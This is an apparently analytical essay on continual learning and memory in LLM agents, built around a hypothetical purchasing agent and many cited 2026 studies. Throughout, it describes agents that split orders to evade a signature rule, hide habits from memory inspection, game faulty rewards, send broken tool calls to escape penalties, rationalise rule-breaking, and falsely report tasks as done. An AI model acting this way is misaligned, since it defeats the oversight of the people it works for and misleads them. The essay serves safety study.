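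A larger context could hold that record without summarising it. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long-context inference* estimates that a million tokens (the pieces of text or image that a model processes) cover up to half an hour of an agent's work recorded as screenshots, and ten billion cover eight months. If text and audio are enough, about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work. Purchasing is mostly text, so the 40 million figure is probably the better guide. Clearing a context that large would be a much more serious reset than clearing one is today.

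More experience may not always help an agent, even if its values don't change. Commenters in *Can you think of exceptions?*, a thread on Hanson's blog, disagree about whether minds become less flexible through use, apart from any ageing of the brain. One had never seen evidence for this in geriatrics. Another pointed out that old scientific paradigms seem to disappear only when the people who hold them die. Neither point is strong evidence about people, let alone AI. A model with fixed weights can't become less flexible in this way, but the agent can accumulate notes and scripts until it treats every new supplier in the way that suited an old one. The firm would then want to clear some of them out from time to time for performance alone.

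### New ideas and changes to the weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, thinks this can't work for open-ended discovery. He means inventing new fields, and then further fields that build on them, with no outside help, as humanity has done since 30,000 BC. He believes that language models can't do this at all. If he is wrong about that, he expects that they would need continual changes to their weights.

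In the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes imagines developers training a model on data with all trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail at tricky questions the books don't answer directly.

His reason is that a model produces each token by passing its context through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can only build on earlier ones. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A model with these concepts in its weights can use them immediately, but one that has only a textbook in its context has to work them all out in one pass through its layers, then do it again for the next token, because its weights haven't changed. A human student is also baffled at first, but her brain changes as she studies,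 and after a few weeks the same sentences make sense.

One commenter objects that a model can write notes as it goes. Each token it produces goes back in at the first layer, so the model could write a clear explanation of matrices and then build on it. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that suit how it processes text. Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain explanations, and the model's notes only add more of the same. The commenter concedes that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thinks that near-future ones might manage it, and that automating AI research may not require anything as deep as reinventing linear algebra.

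Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment. His other evidence is indirect, such as the billions that companies spend on training data and the trouble models have with unusual private codebases. Difficult new proofs wouldn't refute him by themselves, because a model could find them using concepts from its training data. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues the other side and proposes that developers train models to write and use their own memories and documentation. The training would score the model on tasks where the notes are relevant and others where they aren't, and penalise long notes. This proposal is also untested.

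The dispute hardly matters for the purchasing agent, which only has to learn new particulars about familiar ideas such as late deliveries and early-payment discounts, but it matters a great deal for a research agent. Byrnes says the student's notes wouldn't help much if she could send them back in time to her earlier self, who would still need weeks to learn the concepts. If the same is true of AI, a developer who archives a research agent's notes and resets its weights will keep a record of the discoveries but lose the agent's ability to build on them. To keep that ability, the developer would have to keep the changed weights, which are the hardest part of an agent to inspect.

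### Safety benefits of remembering

Silver and Sutton accept that agents which learn over long periods bring extra risks, because people have fewer chances to step in and the agents' thinking may be harder to interpret. But they also see safety benefits. A learning agent can adapt when the world changes, while a fixed system can become badly suited to it. A learning agent could also notice that its behaviour worries people and stop. It would need to retain something between sessions to avoid repeating that behaviour later.

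They also suggest that developers could let people's feedback change the reward. A neural network would combine measurements such as cost and delivery time into a single reward, and the feedback would adjust how it combines them. If a manager complained about missing signatures, the network could start to penalise them. The agent doesn't need a long memory for this, because the operator can keep the adjusted reward and use it to train a fresh copy. But people can only complain about what they notice, and nobody at the pump maker has noticed the split orders. An agent may also learn to avoid complaints either by behaving better or by hiding more of what it does.

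*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers who see an agent misbehave in a new situation could quickly retrain it, and that this might be more robust than adding a line to its instructions. The purchasing agent can already recite the $10,000 rule, so another line might not change much. The post cautions that methods that work well for teaching an agent its job may not work as well for teaching it to behave.

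Developers can get most of this benefit from logs, which are records of the agent's actions that the operator keeps outside the agent. They can find the fault in the logs, retrain the tested checkpoint, test it again and start every instance from the new version. This also protects firms whose agents haven't misbehaved yet. If the fault only appears after months of accumulated notes, developers also need the state in which it appeared, but they can use a saved copy without keeping the original agent running.

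An agent that remembers what it did might also explain its actions better. Developers can train models to confess to misbehaviour, but a model may have lost the relevant part of its context by the time someone asks. According to the post, OpenAI, at least, removes a model's reasoning from the context once the model has answered. If someone asks the purchasing agent in August why it split an order in March, it may not know. A detailed memory would help, provided the agent is honest.

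Logs can replace that memory if the agent's weights never changed. A fresh copy with the old agent's notes and a full log, including its reasoning, has the same information, so its explanation should be about as good. The log is also better evidence, because the agent can't edit it. For an agent like Composer, whose weights do change, the notes and log may not contain the reason for an action. Only the experienced model, or a saved copy of it, could give a first-hand account, and even that account might be wrong.

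Notes in plain language also give monitors something to read besides the agent's actions and reasoning. The post adds that even memories stored as neural activations may be partly readable, if each one corresponds to a particular piece of text. A full log can't replace notes, because it contains every supplier email and doesn't show which ones the agent learned from. A commenter on the post argues that what an agent chooses to remember is probably a richer sign of its values than its outputs, and harder to fake. But it is harder to fake only while the agent doesn't expect anyone to look at its memories. An agent that knows managers read its memory store could write "always get a signature" there and leave the order-splitting in a script. The post predicts research on whether agents' memories are faithful, meaning that they match what drives the agents' behaviour.

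To be useful in this way, the notes have to cover a long period. One week's notes might include a single split order, while six months' notes would show that the agent splits orders as a policy. The firm could archive each week's notes before a reset and compare them later, but the archive would show what 26 separate copies each learned in a week, not how one agent changed over six months. However, an agent that the firm resets every week has no habits built up over six months for an inspector to find.

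The same commenter mentions commitments and deals, which depend on the agent itself lasting. A firm might promise to keep an agent's notes if the agent reports its own rule-breaking. A fresh copy could read about that promise in a log, but the firm would already have broken it by resetting the agent.

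## The case for learning that can be read, limited and undone

Most of what the purchasing agent learns in six months is harmless. If the pump maker could delete the few bad lessons and keep the rest, it would have less need to choose between experience and safety. In the series of posts *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues ask how developers could make learning agents safer now. In one post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, they generally favour learning through text, and hope that companies won't give the public access to agents whose learning has no limit.

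### Bounded and legible updates

A bounded update can't carry an agent arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that testers examined. A legible update is one that people can read and edit, and an opaque update is one they can't. Both properties are matters of degree, and an agent can have either without the other:

- Bounded and legible: the purchasing agent may keep one page of notes about suppliers, and nothing else about it changes.
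- Unbounded and legible: the agent may rewrite its instructions, scripts and workflow as often as it likes. All of it is in English or Python, but after six months little of the tested agent may be left.
- Bounded and opaque: the developer trains the weights on the agent's work, with a penalty for moving away from the tested model's behaviour. Nobody can read what changed, but the total change should stay small.
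- Unbounded and opaque: the developer trains all the weights on each day's work, starting from the previous day's version, and sets no limit on the total change. Composer comes close to this, although the tests before each release would block some changes.

Legibility helps people find a bad lesson, while a bound limits the damage from one they miss.

Limits on learning are hard to set because a small edit can change behaviour a lot. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares a limit on how much of a prompt an optimiser may edit with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. Both restrain learning, but only the KL penalty directly controls how far behaviour diverges. A one-page limit on notes makes them quick to check but does little to limit their effects, since an instruction like "Place orders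 above $10,000 in two parts" takes only seven words.

Even a KL penalty can miss the changes that matter. For a given situation, the KL divergence is the sum, over every possible action *a*, of

p_new(*a*) × ln(p_new(*a*) / p_old(*a*))

Suppose 1% of the agent's decisions concern orders above $10,000. The tested model split 1% of those orders, and the new one splits 99%. The divergence is about 4.5 for those decisions, but only 0.045 averaged over all decisions if nothing else has changed. A model whose every decision was a choice between two equally good couriers would have about the same average if it went from choosing them 50/50 to 65/35. A developer could set a stricter limit for large orders, but only after realising that large orders were the problem.

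A small change to the weights doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), researchers deliberately built fragile versions of small open models, then trained them further on harmless data. The safety scores of a fragile Llama model fell substantially. Because the researchers constructed this weakness, the result is little evidence of how common it is, but it shows that testing a model before an update can't guarantee its behaviour afterwards.

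### Notes and learned instructions

The text memory stores already on sale are the simplest form of learning that people can read. The agent changes its notes by calling a tool, so each change is a separate event that software can log, check or block. According to the post on safety and alignment, a filter can then examine what the agent kept as well as what it saw. The pump maker could hold back any new note about order sizes or signatures until a manager approved it. By contrast, an agent that could read and write stored neural activations without producing text could build on its own reasoning for months without anyone seeing it.

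But an agent may not write down all its habits. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, use a method that forces more of what an agent learns into words. Reinforcement learning stores a rewarded strategy in the weights, whereas their method, a prompt optimiser called GEPA, leaves the weights alone:

1. A model attempts many example tasks under some initial instructions, and a reward function scores its answers.
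2. Another model reads the examples, answers and scores, and proposes better instructions.
3. The process repeats, keeping the instructions that score best.

Biddulph and Carroll tested this in three settings with deliberately faulty rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following it. In the second, simulated users described dubious beliefs, and the model got a higher reward for agreeing with users who had a history of trusting AI uncritically. In the third, the model built chains of linked words and criticised its own work, and could score better by hiding flaws from the grader.

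Prompt optimisation and reinforcement learning both taught models to exploit the rewards. When the optimised instructions led to frequent cheating, they described it in a significant majority of cases. When reinforcement learning led to about as much cheating, the models mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. With the simulated users, the models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned that they treated trusting people differently, while one set of optimised instructions described how to recognise a trusting user and what to tell them. The comparison somewhat favours prompt optimisation, because Biddulph and Carroll chose settings in which a model could cheat without reasoning about it in writing.

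They then had a language model delete the instructions to cheat. Cheating generally fell, and performance on what the researchers wanted improved, because the useful instructions remained. If the pump maker optimised its agent's instructions to deliver orders promptly, it might similarly find "allow nine days for gaskets" next to "split large orders", and delete only the second.

Deleting the explicit instruction sometimes left behind other text that encouraged the same behaviour. A list of recommended jargon, including "Quantum" and "Surveillance", still tended to make the model endorse users' delusions. Examples of cheating could have the same effect as an instruction to cheat. For the purchasing agent, a sample order form showing two orders of $7,000 might be enough to make it split orders. The instructions also may not mention cheating that the model already does unprompted. If the tested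 checkpoint splits orders by itself, the optimiser doesn't need to add an instruction to do so.

### Repeated character training

An agent that learns through its weights needs some other protection. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests continuing its character training, which teaches a model a consistent character, often one described in a written constitution. Developers could give the model a short round of this training before redeploying it each day.

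The post compares this to a protocol from Jackson and colleagues, whose account of Composer doesn't mention character training but does show that frequent redeployment is practical. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The training also taught Composer to send deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, because the system discarded those examples instead of penalising them. Character training would have to counteract learned behaviour like this.

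There is some evidence that mixing a small amount of data about values or safety into later training helps. OpenAI added a small amount of data on beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, to a broader reinforcement learning run, and the model improved on dozens of evaluations. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained several models further on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Direct attempts to talk the models out of their safety rules then worked 20% to 60% of the time, up from about 2%. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 of the original safety samples, the rate was about 2%. Training on chemistry alone also weakened the models' other values, which mostly recovered when the safety samples were included.

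Unlike chemistry lessons, the purchasing agent's work rewards a model for breaking its rules. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this harder case in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then rewarded it for breaking those rules.

In one experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Without character training, the share of these requests that received a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. With character training, the share was 60% after 60 steps, but it had caught up by 120 steps. When the researchers also kept rewarding the model for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the share still reached 65%. In a second experiment, they rewarded cheating on coding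 tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat too, and rewarding them for following the constitution at the same time didn't reduce the cheating. However, these models still cheated less than the original on text tasks unlike the coding ones.

Character training also changed how the models justified themselves. The character-trained models prefaced 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". Models without character training did this for 34% of theirs. A purchasing agent under the same two pressures might keep the $10,000 rule but get better at arguing that it doesn't apply, such as by claiming that two deliveries are two orders.

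None of these experiments alternated daily work with daily character training, so the proposal remains untested. Their results suggest it would work better against gradual forgetting than against a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. In the pump maker's case, fixing the reward would probably help more than another round of character training.

The daily rounds could even cause drift, depending on the method. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called preference training. They labelled answers from the model's latest version as better and answers from an earlier version as worse. If the latest version showed slightly more of some trait, the next round pushed the model further in that direction. A trait the researchers call "bliss" grew a lot, misanthropy moderately and misalignment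 very little. Repeated training on documents the model had generated produced no such growth. Developers who want to keep a model's character steady should therefore avoid using answers from the previous day's version as the worse ones.

### Selective rollback

Selective rollback removes a bad lesson and whatever the agent derived from it, and leaves the rest. Suppose that in March the purchasing agent wrote "splitting orders avoids the signature delay". In April it used this note to write a script that splits large orders. In May it recorded that steel plate takes six days to arrive, based on orders that had skipped the signature delay. In June, because nobody had complained, it added a note that managers would rather not see routine paperwork. The store also has the note about gaskets, which came from delivery records.

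| Item in the store | Full reset | Delete the March note only | Selective rollback, with complete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| March note on splitting orders | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| April script | Gone | Still splits orders | Withdrawn, then rewritten without the split |
| May figure for steel plate | Gone | Still too low | Withdrawn until someone can recalculate it |
| June note on paperwork | Gone | Still there | Withdrawn |
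| Gaskets take nine days | Gone | Kept | Kept |

Deleting only the March note achieves little, because the agent no longer needs it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving an agent an invented secret, deleting the original record, and comparing the agent with a matching one that had never seen the secret. In the main test, on a small open model, a single question recovered the secret from the exposed agent in about two thirds of cases and never from the other. Asking the agent whether it has forgotten is not a reliable test, since models may say they have forgotten information they still hold (Ohrimenko, 2026, *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*).

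Later notes depend on earlier ones because memory software commonly shows a model related old memories along with the new messages, and the model writes new memories based on both. In one test for *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversational turns. Any of those memories could paraphrase an older one without recording the connection.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tracked what happens to summaries, skills and other items after their source becomes invalid. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. The paper's own method left none, but this follows from its design, which withdraws everything linked to the source and assumes the record of links is complete.

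The more informative result is that the method could rebuild less than half of the dependent items. After a deletion, it restored 22.4% on one benchmark and 5.1% on another, not counting items it had marked for outright removal. After a correction, which supplies a replacement for the faulty source, it restored 45.1% and 33.1%. So the pump maker would do better to replace the March note with something true, such as "request the signature when asking for quotes", than to delete it. But if the agent has split every steel order since March, it has no properly signed orders from which to recalculate the delivery time.

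*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that also repairs the work a bad memory has affected. It follows recorded links forward from the faulty memory, keeps anything with independent support, deactivates the rest and repeats only the steps needed for a correct answer. On 150 test cases in shopping, travel and customer support, it corrected 85.3% of the failed answers and kept every good memory. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, corrected 77.3%. But the software's narrower repairs left more of the problem in place. When the repaired memory store went back into use, the failure recurred in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative.

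This method is less suited to value drift because it withdraws an unsupported derived memory only if that memory still contains a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number, date or identifier. That rule is reasonable for the stale and misattributed records in the tests. But a change in values can easily take the form of a general attitude, like the one in the June note on paperwork. That note contains no such detail, so it would probably stay in the store, even though it may be the most harmful note there.

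The method also works only if somebody has identified the faulty memory and the agent recorded that memory's sources from the start. It can't undo orders that suppliers have already filled. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, calls rollback the most under-served capability in the work it covers. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps every old version of a memory for auditing and hides outdated ones from normal retrieval, but treats how to reliably remove derived memories as an open question.

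Even so, rolling back text is far easier than rolling back weights. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that full retraining overwrites every weight without keeping the changes from each lesson separate, so developers keep the old checkpoint to return to. They can confine new learning to an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, but removing the adapter would discard the advice about gaskets along with the order-splitting.

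### Objections to relying on text

Text may be too weak a medium for hard research, as Byrnes's argument about new concepts suggests. Biddulph and Carroll's three settings were simple, yet in two of them no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing the optimiser examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap.

Code may be able to express strategies that prose can't. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) had a language model write strategies as Python programs and revise them after seeing the results. On robotics and other control problems, the programs often did at least as well as conventional reinforcement learning. But the model started with a description of the possible states, the available actions and the reward, which a scientist opening up a new field doesn't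 have.

As a compromise, written rules can guide learning without containing all of it, though whatever they leave out stays hidden in the agent. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, Srivastava (2026) alternates between generating rules and training an agent guided by them, and reports that this helps even when a rule can't fully describe the behaviour. People also performed the tasks better when they had the rules.

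*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* largely concedes that legible learning may not be enough for the hardest problems, such as cancer research, but finds it plausible that it could automate most white-collar jobs. If so, legible learning would be enough for the purchasing agent, provided that competition from rivals with less restricted agents didn't push the firm to loosen its own restrictions.

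Readable files are also easy to copy. The post cites a scenario from a writer called Egg Syntax in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and uses them to start new agents, which doesn't require stealing any weights. The post also cites Alex Mallen's argument that values involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because agents that hold them have a reason to pass them on. An agent that only wants parts to arrive on time has less reason to care what its successors believe.

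The post acknowledges that text is worse than weights in this respect, but treats the spread of values through shared memories that nobody can read as a greater concern. If the travel agent picks up the purchasing agent's trick from a shared text file, an administrator can search for the trick, see which agents read it and remove it. Searching is less useful once the agents have paraphrased the trick or moved the files somewhere the firm can't look. Keeping separate stores and checking notes that pass between agents would help, but would also slow the sharing of useful lessons.

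Finally, a readable note may not be the real cause of an agent's behavior. The jargon list in Biddulph and Carroll's experiment looked like advice on style, and a quick reader wouldn't expect it to encourage delusions. An agent could also write down an innocent reason for a habit that has a different cause, much as the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't cover a shiv.

However, people can test a note's effect by removing it. Cheating fell after Biddulph and Carroll deleted instructions from their prompts, which is evidence that those instructions caused at least some of it. The pump maker could run two copies of its agent on the same simulated orders, one with the March note and the notes derived from it, and one without them. If both copies split the orders, the cause is elsewhere in the memory store or in the model itself.

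## How much accumulated experience is worth

Running the same orders with and without the March note would also show how much the note helps or hurts the agent's work. The pump maker could test all six months of experience the same way, by giving the same orders to three agents: the one that has worked there since January, a fresh copy with all its notes and scripts, and a fresh copy with an empty store. If the old agent does better than the copy with notes, the difference is how much performance the company would lose by clearing the agent's context. If it does better than the copy with the empty store, the difference is the loss from a full reset. Most experiments compare agents with notes to agents without them, so they reveal more about the loss from a full reset than about what good notes leave out.

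### What notes add

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents alone on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no task. The agents could climb hills, stack cubes and throw a rock, and they kept text files of what they learned. Afterwards, the researchers gave these agents and 13 others with blank files an hour on each of four tasks. The model's weights were the same in both groups, so any learning had to come from the files.

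The agents with notes put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for those without notes. The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers, but a hard throw of the rock produces more. Eight of the 13 agents with notes built more than two towers, but only two of the 13 without notes did. When the task was to throw a block onto the highest point from the ground, three agents with notes failed, compared with more than half of those without. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower, possibly because an hour is long enough to learn how.

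The researchers also deleted particular lessons from some of the files. One agent's average fell from six towers to two when it lost its notes about the rock, and its scores on the other tasks didn't change. Another had noted that a block goes much higher if the agent jumps before throwing it. Without that note, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the highest point, up from 60 seconds. However, it got more objects up there, apparently because it went back to carrying and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

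Some notes were wrong. One agent had recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted the note. Two of the agents with notes never got a tower above four blocks, which was worse than any agent without notes.

The tall tower case suggests that a reset does little harm when the agent can relearn the lesson quickly. Relearning is harder with the gaskets, which take nine days to arrive. If the pump maker resets its agent every seven days and keeps no notes, no copy will both place a gasket order and see it delivered, so the agent could work there for years without learning that the supplier is slow.

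On ordinary test questions, memory helps less. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) arranged existing questions on maths, science and tool use into sequences and let models save each attempt, along with whether it was correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, averaged 0.54 without memory. The best of twelve methods for reusing earlier work raised the average to 0.59 by finding similar past tasks and showing them to the model. Four of the twelve did worse than no memory. One of these, which turns past work into reusable workflows, averaged 0.48.

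The best method's gains came mostly from graduate-level science questions, where the score rose from 0.55 to 0.70, and from tool use. Scores on competition maths hardly improved. These models also had the advantage of learning after each attempt whether they had been right, whereas nobody tells the purchasing agent that it shouldn't have split an order.

*Always-On Agents*, which surveys 435 works on agents with lasting state, describes a similar result from Asawa and colleagues (2026). Their benchmark has a hidden structure that an agent can exploit only if it remembers earlier tasks. Dedicated memory systems didn't reliably improve learning, and keeping recent history in the context beat several of them. The survey also describes a cost comparison by Wolff and Bennati (2026), in which plain retrieval was as accurate as the best memory software, and the most expensive software cost 8.4 times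 as much to run as plain retrieval.

Experience can be worth a lot when it contains something the agent couldn't easily work out, like the trick with the rock. It is worth much less when the model can already do the task, and elaborate memory software doesn't seem to change this.

### When the world changes

An experienced agent can also do worse than a fresh one. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built a simple calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the highest priority was 1 in one version of the task list and 4 in the other. An agent first completed a task on one version, then got a similar task on either the same version or the other one, with no warning of the change. Fresh agents did only the second task. After a switch, the service still accepted requests in the old format, but ignored or misread the outdated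 part.

| Documentation | No experience | Up-to-date experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't explain what the values mean | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

These success rates give a rough idea of when experience is worth keeping. Let *p* be the probability that the service has changed since the agent learned to use it. With incomplete documentation, the experienced agent's chance of success is

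(1 − *p*) × 1.00 + *p* × 0.23 = 1 − 0.77*p*

The fresh agent's chance is 0.63, so experience helps as long as *p* is below 0.37/0.77, or about 48%. With complete documentation, the fresh agent is already so good that experience adds little. Even with the lowest figure for fresh agents (88%) and the highest for outdated experience (49%), experience helps only if *p* is below about 24%.

Most services probably change less often than that between tasks, so keeping the experience would usually be better. But this reasoning treats every failure as equally bad, and failures with outdated experience are hard to notice. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience and complete documentation, the agents reported that the task was done. Suppose the gasket supplier changes its order form so that the quantity is in boxes of ten. The purchasing agent enters 200 as usual and reports that it has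 ordered 200 gaskets, but the firm receives 2,000.

Experienced agents seem to fail mainly because they stop checking. When only the documentation listed the right fields, fresh agents always looked them up. Experienced agents looked things up in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. One experienced agent noticed that a tool's current definition no longer listed a field, but used the field anyway because it had worked before. More practice made the problem worse. In one version of the test, agents with outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten.

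A reset would remove the outdated habit, but there are less drastic remedies. Telling the agent that the service had changed barely helped. Telling it to read the documentation raised the success rate to 99% when the instruction came with the request, but lowered the rate to 29% when the instruction was among the agent's standing instructions. This instruction was also nearly useless when the documentation was incomplete. In that case, telling the agent to check the result of each action worked better, raising the success rate from 23% to 69%, though the agent then needed more than three times as many model calls as one with valid experience.

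Xu and colleagues used six models, none of them a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The models differed a lot. Qwen3.8-Flash, for example, checked its work after every change without being told to, and nearly always recovered.

Outdated facts cause similar trouble. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models 74 questions along with memories that included the current answer, then replaced an unrelated memory with an outdated answer. The current answer was still there, and the prompt made clear which was newer. Qwen2.5 fell from 74 correct answers to 33, while Qwen3, a later model, fell from 74 to 65. Better models may therefore reduce this problem a good deal, but the Qwen3 result suggests that adding the new fact isn't always enough and that removing the old one is safer.

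An agent's notes can also be wrong from the start. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines what two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored after conversations in which someone made a proposal and nobody acknowledged it. Of the proposals they stored, the agents recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed. If the purchasing agent asks whether two quotes would be enough for small orders and the manager never replies, the agent may store "two quotes are enough for small orders".

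OpenJarvis also kept the limits on only 4% to 11% of stored proposals with a restricted scope. For example, "Two quotes will do for gaskets this week" could easily become "two quotes will do", which would be a false belief rather than value drift.

### What agents lose as memory grows

Agents can get worse at using their memories even when nothing in the world changes. To measure this, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, generated series of 50 sessions of conversation, about 122,000 tokens per series, on subjects such as household budgets and project decisions. They tested ten memory systems by asking about facts from the conversations at ten points along the way. They measured four kinds of loss:

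- Compression: the system drops a fact while summarising or rewriting its memory.
- Interference: the fact is still in memory, but similar entries crowd it out.
- Revision: a fact has changed, and the agent gives an old version.
- Maintenance: facts disappear after an event such as a change of model.

The results for four of the systems, all using GPT-6 Luna, show how differently they fail.

| Memory system | Facts lost | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value | Further facts lost after a change of model |
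|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full history and searches it | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0% |
| Model manages its own notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24% |
| Memory repeatedly consolidated | 97% | 17 points | 4% | About 0% |

The system that searches the full history keeps every fact but increasingly retrieves the wrong one. With GPT-4o mini, an older model, the agent rarely admitted that it didn't know and increasingly gave a value that belonged to somebody else. The purchasing agent might similarly quote one foundry's discount to another. Consolidation, by contrast, keeps up with changes but loses facts that never change.

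*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) provisionally recommends memory that overwrites old values for facts that get revised, such as addresses and schedules. In its tests, agents that searched an accumulating store often found old and new values together, with no dates to tell them apart. They averaged the two, asked which was right or picked the old one. Overwriting seems right for the gasket supplier's delivery time, but the results for consolidation suggest that the firm should keep the foundry's deposit rule, which rarely changes, somewhere the system won't keep rewriting it.

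Newer models are much better at keeping their own notes. GPT-4o mini lost 76% of the facts when it managed its own notes, while GPT-6 Luna lost 9% and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 1%. But with the system that searched the full history, accuracy fell by the same 37 points for both GPT models. Zhu and colleagues explain that a better model can't use a passage that the search doesn't retrieve.

A newer model can still damage an existing memory. When the researchers replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 in the consolidating system, the system lost a further 64% of its stored facts compared with a run that kept the old model. They found that the losses depended on how the new model rewrote the memory, and that a stronger model could lose more. The pump maker should probably export the store before changing models, as it would before a reset.

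Most of these tests used direct questions. Agents did worse when they had to use the same facts in a task, such as writing an email to "my gym" when the request didn't name the gym. Their failed drafts usually looked complete, and the agents asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of their wrong replies. The purchasing agent might therefore answer correctly when a manager asks how long gaskets take, then fail to allow for that time when placing an order.

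Accumulated experience can do more harm than good. *Always-On Agents* reports that Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that notes a language model kept consolidating helped at first, then helped less, until the agent did worse than one with no memory. The survey attributes this to the amount of consolidation, not to any single bad note.

### One long session or many short ones

The island agents ran for 30 hours, with their context cleared every hour. In early trials without these resets, Cloos and colleagues found that agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of doing nothing, even with compaction. The resets helped. Five minutes before each one, the software prompted the agent to update its files, and the next session began with the agent's general knowledge and a one-line summary of each past event.

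This is useful engineering experience, but the researchers don't report a controlled comparison of long and short sessions. The agents also had no particular task, so they may have been more likely to idle than an agent with orders to place. Cloos and colleagues expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents get better at long tasks.

In a more direct comparison, Xu and colleagues gave agents a second task that depended on information from the first, such as which two people "my review panel" meant. Some agents still had the first conversation in their context. Others started a new session with a file of their own notes, the most relevant parts of those notes, or notes and a saved script. When a change to the service made the earlier experience invalid, success was 53 percentage points lower than with valid experience among agents that kept the conversation, but only 20 to 30 points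 lower among the others.

The researchers didn't test why notes did less harm, but agents with notes looked at the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents that still had the conversation. Perhaps a complete example of a successful request in the conversation is easier to copy than a note describing one. The results measure how much agents lose when a service changes, so they don't show that notes are better when everything stays the same.

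A full record has advantages too. Zhu and colleagues found that a strong model with the whole history in its context could answer nearly all their questions, which few of the memory systems could match. Even then, agents had trouble working out answers from many entries, such as how often a value had changed. In *When Does Memory Help?*, replaying the full history was accurate but used 2.7 times as many tokens, and agents struggled to combine several facts.

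The losses of 1% and 9% over 50 sessions suggest that the pump maker would lose little by clearing its agent's context and keeping the notes, if the work depends mostly on facts and a current model writes the notes. But those sessions came to only 122,000 tokens, and six months of purchasing would produce far more. The tests also cover little of the unspoken knowledge that Patel has in mind, such as a feel for which sales reps to believe. None of these experiments compares an agent that has done a job for months with a fresh copy that has its notes, so the value of what the notes leave out is still mostly a guess.

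### What to carry across a reset

The lessons most worth keeping take a long time to learn and don't change often. The foundry's quarter-end discount is a good example, because a new copy might need three months to discover it. The layout of a supplier's order form is less worth keeping, since a fresh agent can read the current form in seconds, while an agent with an old note may not check it. The gasket supplier's delivery time is somewhere in between, because it takes at least nine days to learn but changed when the supplier moved its warehouse.

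It helps to know where notes like that one came from. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) argues for storing each claim with its source, version, reason and any outstanding checks. If a note says "Gaskets take nine days, based on four deliveries before the warehouse move" instead of just "gaskets take nine days", a new copy has a reason to doubt the figure. Recording sources would also help with the unanswered proposal about two quotes, because the note would have to name the manager who agreed to it, and no manager did.

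However, labels alone won't make an agent check whether its notes are still current. When Xu and colleagues recorded the version of the service in an agent's notes, the harm from outdated experience fell only from 27 points to 20. When they put the current documentation next to the notes, it fell to 10. The pump maker could do the same by attaching the supplier's current form and terms to each order, so the agent sees them without having to look them up.

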